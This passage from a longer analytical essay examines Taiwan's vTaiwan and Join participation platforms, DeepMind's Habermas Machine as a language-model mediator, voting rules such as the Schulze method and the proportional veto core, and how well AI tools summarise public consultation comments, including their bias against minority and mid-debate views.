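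The arrangement lasted about two years. In February 2019 the transport ministry proposed that rental services should charge by the hour or day, which would make ordinary Uber trips impossible. Uber's *Service Continues* says that the ministry left drivers, rental companies, consumers and platforms out of its 60-day consultation. Uber is not a neutral source, but its account contrasts sharply with 2015, when it had a seat in the talks. About 5,000 drivers protested in Taipei in April 2019, according to an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2019), but the rule took effect in June. *Uber on the Brink Again in Taiwan* (2019), published by the American business lobby AmCham Taiwan, blames pressure from the taxi industry. On 1 October, Taiwan News reported, Uber agreed to work with "multipurpose" taxis, another translation of the "diversified" category.

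vTaiwan's influence on all this is hard to isolate. The insurance rule of 2017 matches what participants had agreed on, and so does the demand for proper registration. But the ministry had wanted Uber to obey transport law before anyone voted, and passenger insurance is an obvious thing for a regulator to require. Chen and colleagues mention that London also made drivers' insurance a condition when it let Uber back, and London had no vTaiwan.

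The diversified taxi is a better candidate, since it gave taxi companies a way to compete with Uber and eventually gave Uber a legal way to operate. Someone would still have to show that the ministry took the idea from the consultation rather than from the taxi companies or its own staff. The consensus barely covered the most disputed question, which was whether people could carry passengers in their own cars without joining the taxi or rental trade. The ministry settled that question later, mostly against Uber.

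### The alcohol bill

The other case enthusiasts often mention is online alcohol sales. The finance ministry decided around 2011 to legalise them, but merchants, e-commerce companies and groups worried about children's access to alcohol could not agree on terms. In March 2016 about 450 people discussed the question on vTaiwan. Within weeks they had recommended that only a few platforms sell alcohol, and that customers pay by credit card and collect their orders from convenience stores. Colin Megill of Polis told MIT Technology Review that the deadlock "resolved itself almost immediately". By late April the government had put the suggestions into a bill and sent it to parliament.

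The following month, President Tsai's administration took office and withdrew every bill awaiting approval. Observers thought the new president wanted to set her agenda apart from her predecessor's. The alcohol bill was never reintroduced.

The online alcohol sales case may have been vTaiwan's best deliberation. People who had argued for years without addressing each other's points found terms that met the main objection, and officials wrote those terms into a bill. An election unrelated to alcohol kept the law from changing. In January 2020, one of Tang's interviewers still named the case, alongside Uber, as an example they regularly used.

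### Where the 80% comes from

Supporters often say that vTaiwan discussed 26 issues and that 80% of them led to government action. The claim dates back to at least 4 March 2018, when a contributor added it to g0v's draft page, with a count up to the end of February. It changed as people repeated it.

| Date | Source | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | g0v | 26 cases discussed, 80% leading to "some decisive government action" |
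| August 2018 | MIT Technology Review | The same, quoted from vTaiwan's website |
| January 2020 | Tang's interviewer, on archive.tw | "26 pieces of legislation" |
| 2021 | Participedia | The government "has executed over 80 percent of vTaiwan's proposals" |

The 2018 wording is a much weaker claim than the later versions, because a government can act decisively on an issue without carrying out anyone's proposal or passing a law. The g0v page doesn't define "decisive government action" or list the 26 cases, but it does describe three cases: Uber, an act that lets financial companies run small experiments outside the normal rules, and a consultation on intimate images shared without consent. For the consultation, the page describes an online discussion but no government decision.

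Eighty per cent of 26 is about 21 cases. Tang said in 2020 that the total had not changed much, although a few items had moved from draft to law. The count therefore evidently included drafts. If sending a bill to parliament was enough to count, the alcohol case was a success. Tang also praised a consultation on cyberbullying in which everybody decided that no new law was necessary. That may have been wise, and a government might call it a decision, but most readers of "80% led to government action" would not expect the figure to include a choice to do nothing.

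Even with a generous definition, the selection of cases makes vTaiwan's effect hard to judge. A government body had to back an issue before vTaiwan could start, so some official already wanted to act on each of the 26 cases. The finance ministry, for example, had been trying to regulate online alcohol sales for about four years. A fair test would compare vTaiwan's issues with similar ones that the same ministries handled without it over the same period. If ministries acted on 70% of those, vTaiwan's effect would be much smaller than its own figure suggests. None of these accounts makes that comparison.

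The 80% figure therefore comes from the people who ran the process. It measures how often something followed a consultation, so it can't show how often the consultation was the reason. The online magazine Democracy Technologies and MIT Technology Review both attribute the figure to vTaiwan's website, but a reader who finds it in several places could easily mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

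### A tiger without teeth

By 2018 some of vTaiwan's founders were disappointed. Jason Hsu, an activist turned opposition legislator who had helped start it, called it "a tiger without teeth" because the government could ignore the results. Karen Yu, a legislator from the ruling party, told MIT Technology Review that vTaiwan was "not a huge priority" and had at times come "close to death". C.L. Kao, a co-founder of g0v, worried that if its recommendations were not acted on, the process would look like "openwashing", a pretence of transparency.

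The range of topics was narrow as well. President Tsai's administration used vTaiwan only for digital-economy issues, reasoning that people who cared about those would be comfortable online. Kao thought the government should have tried it on pensions and labour law, which had divided the country. Tang gave a different reason, that the process works best when ministers and legislators know little about a new topic. That makes sense for e-scooters, but it also means that vTaiwan mostly dealt with questions on which few powerful people had yet taken a side.

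Participation was small, with 350 to 2,300 people in each Polis discussion, according to Participedia. The 1,737 participants in the Uber conversation were self-selected and made up roughly one in 13,500 of Taiwan's population. Some accounts say 200,000 people have taken part in vTaiwan, but Participedia gives that number as the size of vTaiwan's mailing list. The alcohol case suggests that a consultation of a few hundred people can still produce a good rule, but a minister has less reason to fear ignoring the result when so few people took part.

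By January 2020 vTaiwan's regulars still met every Wednesday, but they had largely moved from law-making to checking presidential candidates' claims and arranging meetings between supporters of rival parties. Tang mentioned only one current law-making case, on e-scooters, which had produced an agreement but no regulation. In 2022 the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung still listed vTaiwan's weak institutional standing as a limitation and noted that the government could refuse to discuss an issue there.

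Supporters describe this as a success. Tang calls vTaiwan a research arm whose best ideas moved into government, leaving the volunteers free to try something new. Liu and Chiang (2024), in *Civic Technology and Its Role in Digital Democracy*, a report for Taiwan's digital ministry, likewise say that the government's own participation platform has adopted the "essence" of vTaiwan. They add that such partnerships are vulnerable to shifts in political will. Both accounts can be true, since a government can adopt vTaiwan's methods and still neglect the volunteers who developed them.

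### Join and the participation officers

That government platform is Join, which Taiwan's National Development Council launched in February 2015. It is best known for petitions. If a petition gathers 5,000 signatures within 60 days, the responsible agency has to reply within two months, though it doesn't have to agree. The rule resembles the one for the citizens' assembly in Belgium's German-speaking Community.

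A reply from one agency is of limited use when several agencies share responsibility for a problem. In November 2016 the premier approved Tang's proposal that every ministry appoint at least one participation officer, a civil servant who deals with petitioners and with colleagues in other ministries. According to Berman and colleagues, one of whom co-founded the government unit behind the scheme, the officers meet monthly to vote on which petitions deserve a workshop, and they can also propose problems from their own ministries. An officer then spends one to three months interviewing the people involved, collecting evidence and planning the one-day workshop, where petitioners and officials work on the problem together. Officers can use Polis, among other tools, during this process.

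The scheme's clearest success was the redesign of Taiwan's online tax-filing system. In 2017 a designer petitioned against the old system, calling it "explosively user-hostile". The finance ministry's participation officer raised the complaint at the monthly meeting, and over the following months users, designers, officials and contractors held four workshops, where they built paper models of new screens. The ministry's contractor received the final design, and the new system opened in time for the 2018 tax season. A survey later found that 77% of online filers finished within 20 minutes.

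This is better evidence of influence than the Uber case. The complaint was specific, the workshops produced a design, and the contractor had that design before the system changed. The ministry might have improved the site eventually, but it is unlikely to have arrived at the same screens on its own. The problem was also easier, because nobody's income depended on keeping the tax form confusing. Berman and colleagues think the model suits issues that aren't heavily disputed.

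It has sometimes handled more contentious issues. A 16-year-old's petition against disposable tableware led to a workshop that included the manufacturers, and in July 2019 the government stopped about 8,000 businesses and institutions from giving plastic straws to customers eating in. In another case, more than 10,000 people voted on a proposal to cane drunk drivers and sex offenders. Polis showed three camps, one of which thought caning was too lenient, but the statements they agreed on were about prevention, such as alcohol locks for cars.

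Join reaches far more people than vTaiwan did. Tang put its visitors at more than 10 million by early 2020, in a country of 23 million, but few of those visitors changed anything. From 2015 to 2020 people filed 9,228 petitions, and 210 of them, or 2.3%, reached the threshold. By June 2022, 289 of 13,853 had reached it. The officers held 80 workshops up to the end of 2020, some of them on ministries' own proposals, so most successful petitions probably got a written reply and no workshop. Join's users are also unrepresentative of the country. In a 2020 survey, about 83% of active users were between 20 and 49, and 76% had a degree.

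Join also gives the government more control over the agenda. Volunteers ran vTaiwan's discussions, but on Join civil servants choose which petitions get a workshop and then organise it. They publish transcripts and broadcast the meetings, which makes it harder to hide an awkward argument raised in a workshop but does less for petitions they never select.

### Consultations on AI

Taiwan has since used similar methods on artificial intelligence. In 2023 its digital ministry, then under Tang, worked with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project to launch the Alignment Assemblies, which Democracy Technologies describes as a new Polis project. It quotes Tang as saying that they aimed to find out which AI risks most concerned people and to share these with "leading industry experts" who could respond.

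This link was looser than vTaiwan's. The Uber consultation went to a ministry that could write a rule, and even then the link was unreliable. A list of public concerns may inform the companies that receive it, but they don't owe the participants an answer, and voters can't remove them. To show influence, someone would have to identify a company decision that the list changed.

Tang has continued to speak about public deliberation on AI, including in an October 2026 interview for the legal publication Lawfare, *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026). Frazier points out in the introduction that American demand for AI regulation has surged, while polls give only a broad idea of which rules people would accept. Polis and citizens' assemblies can both give a more detailed picture, but Taiwan's experience suggests that finding out what people would accept is easier than acting on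 it.

### Decoupling more than tight coupling

vTaiwan's main weakness was decoupling. Its conclusions reached people with power when a particular minister carried them there, and they could get lost at any point afterwards. The alcohol bill disappeared with a change of government. The Uber consensus shaped some rules, but the ministry could rewrite the settlement four years later without returning to the people who had reached it, or explaining to them why it had changed its mind.

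Under tight coupling, the administration would have kept its reported pledge to turn every Polis consensus item into regulation, with no further check. Any mistakes in the consultation, such as a bad seed statement or a group that never heard about the vote, would then have gone straight into law. Taiwan was well protected against this because officials, legislators, the taxi industry and Uber all had chances to object and used them.

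vTaiwan's link to the government already depended on one person in 2016. After Jaclyn Tsai's government left office in May, vTaiwan had no minister behind it until Tang joined the Cabinet in October. Tang recalled that members of parliament kept it going by asking the premier to commit to it. The proposed Digital Communications Act, which Tang said came out of vTaiwan, would have replaced this personal backing with a legal duty on the Cabinet to respond. Tang blamed the Act's failure on a technicality, since the draft gave the job to the Cabinet as a whole and the president had promised a new digital ministry. In the meantime, Tang said, the "binding power" was something "I'm currently holding".

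## How a language-model mediator writes a group statement

A language-model mediator does some of the writing in a deliberation by drafting a group statement from the members' opinions. Polis can show which statements people accept, but it can't write new ones, and in vTaiwan people had to work out the wording of a rule themselves.

The best-known mediator of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind tested on people in Britain in 2023. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe the system and results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They modelled it on caucus mediation, in which a mediator talks to each side privately and then proposes something that everyone might accept. Group members never address one another.

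### One round, step by step

A group usually has five members. Each spends five minutes writing a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. In the experiments the opinions averaged 65 words, and most gave a reason as well as a position.

A *generative model* reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements. The team made it by further training Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, on statements that earlier participants had rated highly.

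A smaller *reward model* then predicts how each member would rank the drafts. It takes one member's opinion and one draft at a time and gives the draft a score. The team trained it on real rankings from earlier groups, so that the gap between two scores reflects how likely the member is to prefer one draft to the other:

P(prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of y − score of x))

If draft x scores one point higher than draft y for a member, the predicted chance that the member prefers x is 73%. Sorting a member's scores gives their predicted ranking of all 16 drafts.

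The program next runs a simulated election, using the predicted rankings as ballots and picking a winner by the Schulze method, a voting rule for ranked choices. It repeats the drafting and the election to get several winners, which the members then rank themselves. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, report four winners, so the program can write 64 drafts to produce the texts a group reads. It then applies the Schulze method to the members' actual rankings to pick one of the four.

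Each member now writes a private critique of the winning statement. The generative model gets the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement, and the drafting, prediction and ranking start again. Members then choose between the first winner and the revised one. The cycle could continue, but the experiments stopped after one set of critiques. The whole round took about 15 minutes.

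The simulated election seems to matter more than the drafting. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later assessment by several of the developers, reports tests in which the team removed parts of the system. The election did the most to win members' endorsement. The specially trained system also did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger general-purpose model working from instructions alone. Both models are old, so a current chatbot might match the specially trained system.

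### How the voting rule can change the winner

The Schulze method compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other one wins. Sometimes no statement does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With three statements, the method in effect ignores the narrowest of those wins. With more, it compares chains of wins and judges each chain by its narrowest win. The team chose this method because near-identical drafts don't split the vote, and a language model may write the same compromise several times.

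Suppose two parents and a haulier from the village discuss the school road, and the generative model drafts three statements.

| Statement | First parent | Second parent | Haulier | Statements it beats | Lowest placing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban lorries from the road | 1st | 1st | 3rd | 2 | 3rd |
| Allow lorries after nine o'clock | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd | 1 | 2nd |
| Leave the rules as they are | 3rd | 3rd | 1st | 0 | 3rd |

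The ban beats each of the other statements by two votes to one, so it wins under the Schulze method even though the haulier ranks it last. Given the same opinions, a rule based only on each statement's lowest ranking would choose the nine o'clock compromise, which nobody ranks last.

The developers have tried something like the second rule. A 2022 predecessor of the Habermas Machine used predicted levels of agreement instead of rankings. The team compared ways of combining them, from counting everyone equally to a "Rawlsian" rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, that considered only the most dissenting member. Tessler, Evans and colleagues prefer rankings because it is doubtful that strength of feeling can be compared between people, and because people could gain influence by exaggerating theirs. Rankings also have a drawback, because a haulier who would lose the business counts for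 no more than a parent with a mild preference.

### What the experiments found

The study involved 5,734 adults living in the UK, including people whose answers trained the models. The comparison with human mediators involved 439 of them, in 75 groups. The team randomly chose one person in each group as mediator, trained the mediators to write group statements and offered them a bonus for each statement their group preferred. For every question, the other members saw one statement from the human mediator and one from the machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

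That is a modest lead over people who are not professional mediators. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the team controlled for length. Another 155 people from outside the groups rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

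That contest left out the critiques because neither side could revise its statement. The team tested the critiques in three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. To check whether people simply favour a text they have worked on, the team had another 245 participants write critiques and then compare statements that used them with statements that ignored them. These participants still ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

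Tessler and colleagues measured agreement within a group by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's. A group split four to one scores 60 points (80 − 20), and an evenly split group scores zero. The score rose by about eight points on average. When one person in a group of five joins the larger side, the score rises by 40, so the average gain is equivalent to roughly one such switch in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that agreed completely rose from 23% to 39%. When participants were asked after each round whether their view had changed, about 60% of responses were that it had not.

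The team also had 372 people read and rate one another's opinions without any group statement, and they remained as divided as before. This suggests that reading other people's views doesn't by itself explain the effect of mediation. But these people couldn't reply to each other either, so the experiment doesn't show that AI mediation works better than conversation. The effect also may not be specific to AI, since the team found similar convergence, in an exploratory analysis, in rounds where the human mediator's statement had won.

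To see whose opinions shaped the statements, the team used a separate language model to place every text on a line from a plain "no" to a plain "yes". The team then estimated how far each group statement leaned towards the majority's opinions or the minority's. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. If the majority's opinions were at 1 on the line and the minority's at 0, the average statement would have moved from 0.71 to 0.64.

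Members' own opinions tended to shift slightly towards the majority, although the text gave dissenters more space. The majority gained supporters in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. The majority may have had better arguments, or a text built around its view may have been persuasive, and the experiments can't separate the two explanations.

Most participants came from an online recruitment site, so the team repeated the procedure with 200 people who matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. This "virtual citizens' assembly" met for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions. Members endorsed the statements about as strongly as the earlier groups had, and division fell again. Views on Brexit did not change, but on five questions opinion moved in the same direction across the groups. For example, support for reducing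 the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier asylum rules rose from 39% to 51%.

When separate groups all shift the same way, the mediator may be steering them. The team checked whether groups moved in the direction their statements leaned and found no significant link, but with one assembly of 200 people, they could easily have missed a modest one.

### What the experiments left out

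No decision depended on the statements, which may have made participants more generous in judging them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues ask whether participants would still act in good faith if the political stakes were real.

Repeated use could make this harder because the system assumes that members write what they think. A haulier who had been through the process many times might learn that a furious opinion shifts the draft more than a mild one, and start to exaggerate. The assembly met only three times, so members had little chance to learn this.

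The study also provides little evidence about effects outside the group. The outside judges rated the quality of the statements, which is different from accepting them as a basis for policy. The final surveys came right after the discussions, so they can't show whether changes of mind lasted.

The assembly had no expert witnesses or fact-finding stage, and the machine does not check facts. If all five members share a mistaken belief about which road the near misses happened on, the group statement will probably repeat it. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the machine should be part of a larger process.

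A language model also generated the questions, using 175 examples that the team had written. The team then removed questions that might provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that this gives the designers control of the agenda, but accepts that the machine could also work on questions that participants choose. Because the team filtered the questions, the results may not hold for the subjects people find hardest to discuss politely.

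### From five people to a thousand

The developers see the language-model mediator's main promise in large groups, because no person can read a thousand opinions and draft a fair statement in an afternoon. They had tested it only on groups of up to five, which can often manage with a human mediator. Low and colleagues also point out that a faster mediator saves participants no effort, since they must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

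Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that a larger group could end up with a short, bland statement, because a thousand people will agree on less. Errors would also be harder to catch, because people in a group of a thousand, unlike those in a group of five, can't tell when the statement contains an opinion that nobody expressed.

As a remedy, the developers suggest working in layers. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would produce a statement. The machine would then look for agreement within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which makes the result easier to check than one enormous summary. But the method might underrepresent minorities who are scattered across tables. If two people at every table share an objection and it gets little space in each table's statement, it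 could disappear at the second level even though 200 residents hold it. The developers say the layered method still needs testing in real settings.

They also worry that the reward model may predict some members' preferences less accurately than others', which would make the election unfair even if the program counted the votes correctly. Language models may interpret people's writing less accurately when it is in non-standard English or another language. The developers suggest letting members see and correct their predicted rankings. This is practical with a few drafts, but few people would check a ranking of 16 drafts.

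### A veto in proportion to size

Chooi and colleagues think the Schulze method is the wrong rule for finding common ground, because it lets even a slight majority override everyone else. The weight that minorities received in the 2024 experiments was an average, so the haulier's view could still receive little or no weight in a particular group.

They propose the *proportional veto core*, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It guarantees that a minority can block statements in proportion to its size. Some members can together block a statement if

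(their share of the group) + (the share of statements they all prefer to it) > 1

A minority of 30% can therefore block a statement if its members all prefer more than 70% of the available statements to it. The core is the set of statements that no person or group can block. According to *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026), researchers have applied the idea to locating wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel.

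In the village, the haulier is a third of the group and prefers two of the three statements to the ban. These fractions sum to exactly 1, which is not enough to block the ban. If the model adds a fourth draft, a lower speed limit, and everyone ranks it just below the nine o'clock compromise, the haulier prefers three of the four statements to the ban. The sum rises to 1.08, which is enough to block it. The parents can jointly block the speed limit and the status quo in the same way. Only the compromise remains, although the ban would still win under the Schulze method.

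Members can find such a statement by taking turns to strike out the draft they like least. If the parents and the haulier each remove one of the four drafts, the compromise remains, whatever order they go in.

The number of drafts also matters in the real system. With 16 drafts and five members, each member could block the three they liked least. But the members themselves rank only four statements, and at that stage a lone dissenter couldn't block any (1/5 + 3/4 = 0.95).

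Chooi and colleagues extend the guarantee to all the statements a model might produce. Their method samples a set of drafts, then repeatedly picks a random member to strike one out until only one remains. They prove that the number of drafts needed grows with the desired precision but not with the population. Halving the permitted error takes roughly four times as many drafts.

They tested the idea on simulated voters, using a language model to play 100 different people on each of six topics. For every winning statement, they calculated how far the guarantee would have to be relaxed before nobody could block the statement. On abortion, the average was 0.0008 for a veto method, 0.011 for the Schulze method and 0.087 for plurality voting, which counts only first choices. The veto method was expected to do well because it is designed to satisfy this measure. The Schulze method's shortfall is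 small, at about one percentage point, so the argument for replacing it depends more on occasional bad results than on typical ones.

The same tests support having some kind of election. When a language model read 20 opinions on abortion and wrote a common-ground statement without an election, the shortfall was 0.006 for a mixed population but 0.23 for a population of conservatives. The latter was worse than the 0.18 shortfall for a statement picked at random.

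A veto also protects a member less when many drafts are alike. If ten of twelve drafts were versions of the lorry ban, the haulier could block only three of them. The Schulze method avoids this weakness because exact duplicates don't affect its result. Chooi and colleagues answer with a case where ignoring duplicates does harm. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements, which voters see as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, it wins under the Schulze method, whereas a veto lets the minority block it. Both points are sound, so whoever supplies the drafts partly determines how much power each member's veto has.

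A group could also publish more than one statement. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends the veto core to votes with several winners, which might suit a group whose members can't honestly sign the same text.

### Agreement without argument

Critics object that selecting the statements people are most likely to endorse will favour agreeable wording and hide conflict. Connor made a similar complaint about Polis. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement such a machine produces. Palomo Hernández argues that the designers misread Habermas, who thinks people must be open to agreement when they argue but need not reach it. In this view, a machine that always returns an agreement can't show that two sides are irreconcilable.

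A group statement can record what members disagree about, but nothing in particular would lead the machine to select one that does unless members like it. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, would require every statement to name the unresolved conflicts and let members challenge any clause that misrepresents them.

The other main objection is that people who never address each other are not deliberating. Henrik Skaug Sætra, in *Computation and Deliberation* on BLOG@CACM, compares the participants to people isolated in pods. He argues that people come to trust and respect each other by dealing with one another's disagreement, and notes that the 2024 study didn't measure whether its participants did.

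José Luis Martí of Pompeu Fabra University put a similar point to the developers at a talk in February 2025. According to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), Tessler acknowledged that the approach is "minimally deliberative" and spoke of hybrids that would keep parts of face-to-face discussion. Tessler, Evans and colleagues also say that the machine should supply proposals for further discussion, not make binding policy.

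Systemic theorists can accept this reply in principle if citizens reason with one another at some other point in the process, as Owen and Smith would require. The 2024 experiments had no such stage, so the larger process is proposed but untested. If the village council opened a public meeting with the nine o'clock statement, the parents and the haulier could question it and each other. If the council used the statement as a reason to cancel the meeting, they would never have to answer one another.

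## How AI summaries carry public input to officials

People who answer a government consultation send in written comments, and the officials who decide usually work from a summary. The commenters rarely get to read that summary and object to it, as members of a five-person group can with the statement a mediator writes for them. Sense-making software sorts the comments and helps to summarise them. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* presents this software as a way for governments short of staff and money to get through large numbers of contributions.

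In the full process, officials collect comments. Software then splits each comment into separate claims, groups the claims by theme and summarises each theme, and officials receive a report. Some tools skip a step. Consult, built by the UK government's Incubator for AI, attaches themes to whole comments without splitting them. The UK Department for Transport tried splitting comments first but preferred to have language models read them whole, according to its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). Google's Jigsaw unit publishes Sensemaker, an open-source tool for similar work.

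### A concern that 200 people share

Suppose a ministry proposes to ban heavy vehicles near schools at drop-off time and receives 10,000 comments. In 200 of them, parents of disabled children point out that the ban would cover the adapted minibuses that bring their children to school. If the ministry learned of this problem, it could fix it with a one-line exemption.

The concern can be lost during *collecting*, before any software runs. Some parents may never hear of the consultation, and a form whose only question is "Do you support the ban?" discourages others from mentioning minibuses. A careful reader of the report could notice a badly worded question but could not tell which concerns people never submitted.

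*Splitting* can miss a claim or cut it off from its context. If the software misses mentions of the minibuses in 20 long comments that are mostly about speeding, the report will still count those comments under speeding, so nothing will look wrong. Another parent writes, "I support the ban, but not if it stops the minibus." The software splits this into one claim in favour of the ban and one about transport for disabled children, losing the condition.

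*Grouping* can split the remaining 180 comments between themes. The software might file 100 under "exemptions", with requests from builders and bakeries, and 80 under "accessibility". DSIT's *Consult*, an official record of how the tool works, gives "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper" as examples of topics from a consultation on food advertising. Labels like these name a subject but don't include anyone's reasons. A reader would have to open the theme and read its comments to find out about the minibuses.

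Summarising favours whatever is most common within a theme. If 900 comments ask for exemptions and most come from businesses, a two-sentence summary will probably be about businesses. The summary would be accurate about what it covers, so a reader would have little reason to check it.

*Reporting* can remove the concern even if every earlier step went perfectly. The software might keep all 200 minibus comments together under a clear label. But if the report lists only the ten largest themes and the tenth has 450 comments, the minibuses, at 2% of comments, won't appear. Readers can at least see that the list stops at ten, though they can't tell which themes came next.

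A cut-off like this treats comments as votes. The Department for Transport warns against that because respondents to a consultation are self-selected and a common theme is not necessarily more important to the decision. A campaign can also produce thousands of similar comments in a week, which parents who don't know each other are unlikely to do.

### What Consult's accuracy figures measure

Consult first looks for themes in all the available answers to a question. Officials edit the list of themes, and a language model then assigns one or more to each answer. A dashboard shows how often each theme came up, and officials can also read the original answers there.

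The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested how well Consult assigns themes to answers, using a consultation about disability benefits with 17 questions and 125 reviewers. In the main test, reviewers worked alone on answers with Consult's themes already ticked, and corrected the themes if necessary. They left the themes unchanged on 73% of 70,738 answers.

The evaluation also reports an F1 score, which combines the share of correct themes that Consult found with the share of its themes that were correct. If a reviewer chooses themes A, B and C and Consult chose only A and B, the F1 score for that answer is 0.8. Consult averaged 0.816. In a separate test on 17,000 answers, two reviewers corrected the themes assigned to each answer. Their final themes were identical 65% of the time, and their F1 score against each other was 0.710.

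The Incubator concludes that reviewers agreed with Consult more than with each other, but the reviewers all started from Consult's ticks, which makes this result likely for almost any reasonable tool. If two reviewers each independently leave 73% of answers unchanged, they will both leave an answer unchanged only 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73). Unless they make identical corrections to many of the rest, they will match each other less often than they match Consult.

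Consult's performance also varied. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 score of 0.76 in the first evaluation on a live consultation, about cosmetic procedures in Scotland, with 60% of answers unchanged. On campaign responses to the benefits consultation, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In a follow-up with single reviewers, it scored 0.86. The Incubator calls the results "sufficiently encouraging" but doesn't explain why the score nearly doubled.

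The loss of the minibuses would not show up in any of these figures. If Consult got all 200 comments completely wrong, its average F1 score over 10,000 comments would fall by at most 0.02. The Incubator also checked whether reviewers' corrections changed the ranking of themes. Themes moved by half a place on average, but the check left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers.

Reviewers could also mark an answer "none of the above" if no theme covered a point it made. They did so for 4.5% of answers, which the Incubator takes as reassurance that no common theme was missing. At that rate, 450 of the ministry's 10,000 comments would fall outside the list, and these could include all 200 about minibuses. When Consult attached themes to answers, it also missed themes more often than it attached wrong ones, with reviewers adding 19,047 themes and removing 6,498.

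The Incubator checked for unequal treatment of disabled respondents. Reviewers chose "none of the above" for 4.41% of answers from people who reported a disability or health condition and 4.39% from people who didn't. This is good evidence that Consult's themes didn't neglect disabled respondents as a group, though they could still have missed a concern specific to one condition.

The Department for Transport ran a stricter test of its own tool, which it developed with the Alan Turing Institute. People analysed answers to 11 questions without seeing the tool's output, and the tool found 124 of their 165 themes, or 75%. In live use, where officials started from the tool's list and revised it, the figure was 90%. The starting list may explain only part of the gap, because the tests used different data and the department upgraded its models along the way. In the first test, half of the tool's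 themes matched none of the themes people had listed. The department did not establish whether people had missed those themes or thought them too minor, or whether the tool had produced themes that weren't in the answers.

### Whose opinions a summary represents

F1 scores measure how accurately comments are sorted. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called DeliberationBank to test whether the finished summaries represent people. For the dataset, 300 people in the United States answered each of ten questions on subjects such as tipping, tariffs and health insurance, giving 3,000 opinions.

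Five language models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. The team then recruited 4,500 other people. Each wrote their own opinion on a question and rated a summary from one to five on how well it reflected their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

The team used these judgements to train a small model to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's real ratings, where 1 would be perfect. This is moderate, but higher than the best general-purpose language model's correlation of about 0.20. The team then used the trained model to score summaries by 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1. Average scores ranged from 0.550 to 0.622, so the choice of model made a modest difference. Summaries improved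 as the models received more opinions, but stopped improving at about 100.

To examine minority views more closely, the team collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their view differed from most Americans'. Every model represented the people who said yes less well than the others. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs, or about 0.6 points on the raters' five-point scale, and was about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. The team also used software to pick out unusual opinions across all ten original questions. These scored 0.036 lower on average, compared with a difference of 0.001 for opinions picked at random.

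Part of this gap would exist even in a fair summary, because a summary that gives each view space in proportion to its support will satisfy someone in a small minority less than someone in the majority. The judge may also be less reliable on unusual opinions, because it saw fewer of them in training. But the gap appeared in all 18 models, so a ministry couldn't count on removing it by switching suppliers. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

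Zhu and colleagues list sensitivity to input order among the models' weaknesses, but their own test of it found no consistent pattern. They gave two models 500 or 1,000 comments and checked whether a comment's place in the list affected how well the summary represented it. Scores varied, but they were not consistently higher for comments at the beginning, middle or end.

### Speakers in the middle of a debate

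*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) used five models to summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. The order of the speeches strongly affected the summaries.

Cunningham and colleagues needed a new way to score the summaries, because standard measures compare a summary with the debate as a whole. In a toy debate about office doughnuts, a summary that swapped two speakers' positions scored 0.72 on a standard measure, while an accurate paraphrase scored only 0.62. The researchers therefore had a separate model extract what each summary attributed to each speaker, then compared this with the original speech. Human checkers found 96% of a sample of these extractions accurate.

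When the models summarised a whole debate at once, they generally represented people who spoke in the middle worse than those who spoke at one or both ends. The two Claude models favoured early speakers. Two smaller models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured late speakers and left out many in the middle. GPT-5 showed much less bias. Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention did not help.

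In hierarchical summarising, the models first summarised each speech separately under set headings, including the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments and any proposals. In the fullest version, they then summarised all the positions together, did the same for each of the other headings, and combined the results into one text. This greatly reduced the effect of speaking order, although the earliest speakers were slightly disadvantaged in three of the five models.

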